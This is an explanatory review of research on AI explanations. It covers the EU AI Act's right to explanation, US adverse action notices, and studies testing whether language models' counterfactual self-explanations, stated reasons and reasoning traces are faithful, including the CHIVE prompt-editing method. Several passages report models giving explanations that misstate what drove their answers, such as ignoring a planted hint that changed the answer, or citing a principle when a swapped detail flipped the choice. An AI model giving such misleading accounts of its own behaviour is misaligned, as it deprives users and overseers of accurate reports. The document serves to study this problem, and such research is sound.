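Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, that postponed several parts of the Act but not Article 86. The law firm alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that 2 August 2026 remained the start date for remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone. On the wording of the law, Article 86 therefore applies now.

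However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on a right that depends on this classification before then. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many people may therefore have to rely on the GDPR for some time.

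### Reasons for refusal in US law

US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision in an adverse action notice. *The Hidden Assumptions* groups these reasons with counterfactuals as "feature-highlighting explanations", because both pick out a few features and leave the rest of the model undisclosed. The paper notes that counterfactuals appeal to lenders partly because they seem to automate compliance with the law.

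The two kinds of explanation contain different information, though. A principal reason such as "insufficient income" names a feature but not the income that would have been enough. A counterfactual gives that figure but may omit another feature that was also necessary for the refusal, as when Bank B's letter mentions only debt. In the earlier example, both banks could truthfully list high debt and low income as the principal reasons. The applicant would not learn from such a notice that Bank B would have approved the loan if either had been different, while Bank A required both to change.

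## Explaining language-model behaviour by editing prompts

One way to get a counterfactual explanation from a language model is to ask it what would have changed its answer. The reply is a prediction about the model's behaviour, and it can be wrong. Editing the prompt and running the model again takes more work, but it measures whether the edit changes the answer.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

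In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can produce counterfactuals that are both valid and minimal. Because a text has too many possible edits to try them all, they used three tasks with few possible inputs. The models judged whether a person earns over $50,000 from age and education (1,920 combinations), whether a house costs over $1.5 million from its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600), and whether a patient has heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936). A template turned each combination into a short description. The researchers ran each model on every description to map its whole decision boundary, so for any input they could look up the closest one that flipped the model's answer.

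They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which for numerical features is the average change as a fraction of each feature's range. The excess distance is how much further the proposed counterfactual x′ lies from the original x than the closest valid one, x*:

excess = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*).

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old earns less than $50,000 but would change its prediction if the person were 34. Ages in the data span 79 years and education spans 23 steps, so x*, which changes only the age, is at a distance of (4/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.03. If the model instead generates a counterfactual with an age of 45 and six more steps of education, its distance is (15/79 + 6/23)/2 ≈ 0.23, which exceeds that of x* by 0.20.

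Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They asked only for a counterfactual in one prompt, and in the other they asked for the smallest change that would flip the answer and explained how to measure it. They gave each altered description to the model in a new conversation so that its earlier answer could not influence the result. They calculated excess distance using only the valid counterfactuals.

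| Measure | Any counterfactual | Minimal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on the income data, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly minimal, average over all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| o3's excess distance on income, house prices, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the prompt didn't ask for a minimal change, the models mostly overshot the boundary. When o3 had to alter a house so that it would cost over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That counterfactual is valid but gives almost no information about where the boundary lies. When the prompt did ask for a minimal change, the models usually stopped short of the boundary, which is worse for the reader because the explanation is then false.

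Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. An unstable decision boundary was not the cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, since 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the main problem either, because the reasoning models picked the closest of four options at least 98% of the time. However, in 30 reasoning traces, a DeepSeek-R1 model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the altered input, and it often wrote as if some other system made the decision. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

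The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and far stronger ones have since appeared, but the more capable of the seven were not clearly better at the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) is newer but also used models from 2024, ten of them from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models edited film reviews to reverse their own verdict, or edited a text to change whether a given statement followed from it.

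Larger models flipped their verdicts far more often. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, the smallest Llama model flipped its verdict on 4% of film reviews and the largest on 89%. For Qwen the figures were 12% and 87%. Across both tasks, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When asked for minimal changes, the large models did much better than the models in the tabular tasks, perhaps because the task was easier. Almost any sentiment classifier will call a review positive once "dull" has become "engaging", so a model can flip its verdict with little information about how it classifies text. Finding the age at which its prediction of someone's income changes is harder. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how much of the original text survived, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

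One of their prompts had the model list the words behind its verdict before editing them. The edits then overlapped more with the words people had marked as evidence, and usually stayed closer to the original text, but they did not reliably flip the verdict more often. On film reviews, the share of edits that flipped the verdict fell from 94% to 83% for the largest Qwen model and rose from 82% to 89% for the largest Llama model.

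### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Most people who ask a model to explain itself want reasons rather than an altered input. Researchers can test such free-form explanations for simulatability, as Kim and colleagues did for game-playing networks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the second question in each pair described a real case that differed from the first in at most two features.

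Five language models, four of them also among the 18, served as observers. Each saw the first question, the model's answer and the second question, and predicted the model's answer to the second. It then predicted again with the model's explanation of its first answer. If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

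For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of 100% would mean that predictions were perfect with the explanation, 0 would mean that the explanation didn't help, and a negative value would mean that it made predictions worse. Dividing by the possible gain matters because a five-point rise removes half of the errors when accuracy starts at 90%, but only a tenth when it starts at 50%.

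The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap, depending on the model. The smallest models did worst, but size made no clear difference among the strongest ones. Average NSG also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30%.

In 5% to 15% of cases, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The paper calls this "egregious unfaithfulness". In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The 5% to 15% probably includes some questions that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation, since the definition does not require that they would have predicted correctly without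 it.

Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who knew Qwen3 32B's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for observers who read its explanations.

These results are compatible with the poor results for self-generated counterfactuals, because the two tests require different knowledge. Suppose a model calls a patient high-risk when blood pressure is above 128, and a patient has a reading of 135. The explanation "mainly because of high blood pressure" will help an observer predict that a similar patient with a reading of 110 is low-risk. But if the same model is asked for the smallest change that would flip its answer, it might wrongly propose 132, which is still above the threshold. The 2026 study also grouped numerical features into broad ranges, so observers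 rarely needed to know an exact threshold. It also used newer models, which may explain some of the difference.

### Information about the task and information about the model

An explanation can help an observer simply by giving information about medicine or incomes. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements. This suggests that the models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, although another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

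Results on reading-comprehension questions are similar. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about the same passage. Seeing the step-by-step reasoning that Llama-3-8B wrote before its first answer raised the rate of exact matches by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning raised it by an average of 18 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting the other two models. Much of the reasoning was therefore about the passage rather than about Llama. Explanations written after the answer raised the rate by only 3 to 4 points.

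The gain also depends on who is predicting. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model had less to gain because it already predicted well without them. Explanations also improved people's predictions. In this study, reasoning and after-the-fact explanations helped about equally, so the large difference between them on reading comprehension may not hold for other tasks.

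*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) shows how such scores can mislead when language models replace people as observers. The observers had to predict a text classifier's output, such as the profession it would assign to a biography. They mostly classified the text themselves, and adding an explanation changed few of their predictions. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this, but an explanation that only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" then scored higher than every real concept-based method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on many cases where the classifier is wrong, since an observer that only classifies the text itself will fail on those.

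### Planted hints

Another common test is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and run the model with and without it. If the model answers B only with the hint, the hint changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models have followed planted hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

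The test is easy to run and has a clear right answer, but it covers only one kind of influence, which the researcher chose in advance. It also becomes less informative as models improve, because when the hint doesn't affect a model's answer, there is no influence for the explanation to mention. Mayne and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer simulatability, which uses changes that should affect the answer.

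### Searching for causes with CHIVE

In ordinary use, nobody knows beforehand which part of a prompt caused a strange response. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, introduces CHIVE, an automated procedure for identifying the cause.

1. **Sample.** Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
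2. **Screen.** Have a second language model flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response, and this question stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and collect 30 new responses to each version. Another model answers the fixed question for every response, which gives the new rate of the behaviour.
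4. **Verify.** Have a language model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard weak cases.

In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the explanation gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

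The agent's other edits tested rival explanations. Karvonen and colleagues turn such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points, count it as false if the rate moved by at most 15, and exclude it otherwise. The last column applies these thresholds to the example.

| Edit | Responses with the error (%) | Claim that the edit matters |
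|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3 | True |
| Rename only "max" | 17 | True |
| Rename only "min" | 7 | True |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57 | Left out |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93 | False |
| Add a comment on what each parameter does | 73 | False |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43 | Left out |

The wide gap between the thresholds makes a chance result less likely, since a rate based on 30 responses can easily be off by 10 points. The results show that the error depended on the two names occurring together, not on the surrounding script. They do not show how the network produced the error.

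Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured outcomes as facts. The agent's written explanation may be incomplete or partly wrong, so they do not use it for scoring. For the evaluation, they keep only claims with a concrete cause, drop edits that changed several things at once, and have another agent repeat each edit to confirm the effect. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims. An investigation costs about one to two dollars.

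CHIVE can also expose misleading reasoning when the prompt contains no planted hint. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

### Whether reading activations helps to predict the effect of an edit

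Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words. The third is a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature. They chose these tools because each had helped investigators uncover hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model.

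An agent read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true, using either no tool or one tool up to five times. The table gives AUROC for three language models used as the agent. The model under study was Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
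| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini perform worse. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the model under study, and when the agent could use the tools more often.

The agents did not ignore the tools. The outputs usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but the agents needed the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated such a link for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit mattered. It also tended to push Claude towards predicting no effect, which lowered accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that did not.

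In one case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc" whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. The agent correctly guessed where the name came from without the autoencoder's descriptions, which suggested that the model had produced the name by association with famous streamers.

Trained behaviours may have been easier for these tools because those behaviours add something to the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place, but a cause that is an ordinary feature of the prompt does not stand out.

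The tools did not include probes, so the experiment does not directly test them. Each new cause would need its own probe, and a probe that detected the names "max" and "min" would still not show that those names caused the error.

Karvonen and colleagues describe several limits. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit, so the test is a proxy for cases where no clean edit exists, such as whether a model acted differently because it suspected a test. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated behaviour. The rules let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high a score is possible under these conditions. The researchers still think the tools can be valuable, but say causal claims based on them should count only as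 "suggestive evidence".

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Each model learned from roughly 40,000 examples, each containing one of its own conversations followed by a claim to answer yes or no. On new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without this training.

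The training also helped with planted hints, although it had not included any. In one test, users asked whether the person who wrote a post had behaved badly and added their own opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said that removing the opinion would change its answer. After training, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model became better at ranking cases but still rarely predicted a change, and it recognised only 11% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered.

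Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at identifying whether a planted hint had affected its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The smaller model learned to attribute its answer to the hint whether or not it had mattered, doing so in 84% of cases where the user's opinion had affected the answer and 82% of those where it had not. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific statements that were often wrong.

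Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model's reasoning instead. They reward reasoning that lets another language model predict the answer to an altered question. For hints, they score the result with

G = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)),

where recall is the share of influential hints that the observer detects from the reasoning. If the reasoning always blames the hint, recall is 1 but so is the false-positive rate, and G is 0. Training raised G by about 35 percentage points. A model may follow hints as much as before and still score well, since the method rewards only an honest account of their influence.

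The training raised the observer's accuracy by only 2 points on more general changes to the prompt, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. The gains from training on hints in favour of an answer also did not carry over to hints against one. A large gain on planted hints is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations have become more faithful in general. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also uses simulatability as a training objective, to help people anticipate when a model will comply, refuse or misbehave.

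### Whether a model has inside information about itself

Training can change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe. Its explanations may then fit the old model rather than the new one. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this by training Qwen3-8B on fixed records of its original behaviour, with the loss

loss = explanation error + λ × drift.

The drift term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their original values, and λ sets how strongly training keeps them close to those values.

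With λ = 1, some answers still changed. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases on planted hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals, although it had never been given records of that behaviour. With λ = 0, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

Guo and colleagues also copied activations between prompts with hints. When copying shifted the model's answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ = 0. This suggests that the answer and the explanation came to rely on the same parts of the network.

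A stricter test compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of another model given the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of their own behaviour and on records of each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They report that earlier work with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on planted hints, and they are unsure why their result differs. One possible reason is that a wider range of behaviour requires more training before the advantage appears.

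The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that this kind of inside knowledge is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. It cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than other models' temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Where a model has no advantage in predicting itself, a separate model trained on the same experiments could predict its behaviour just as well.
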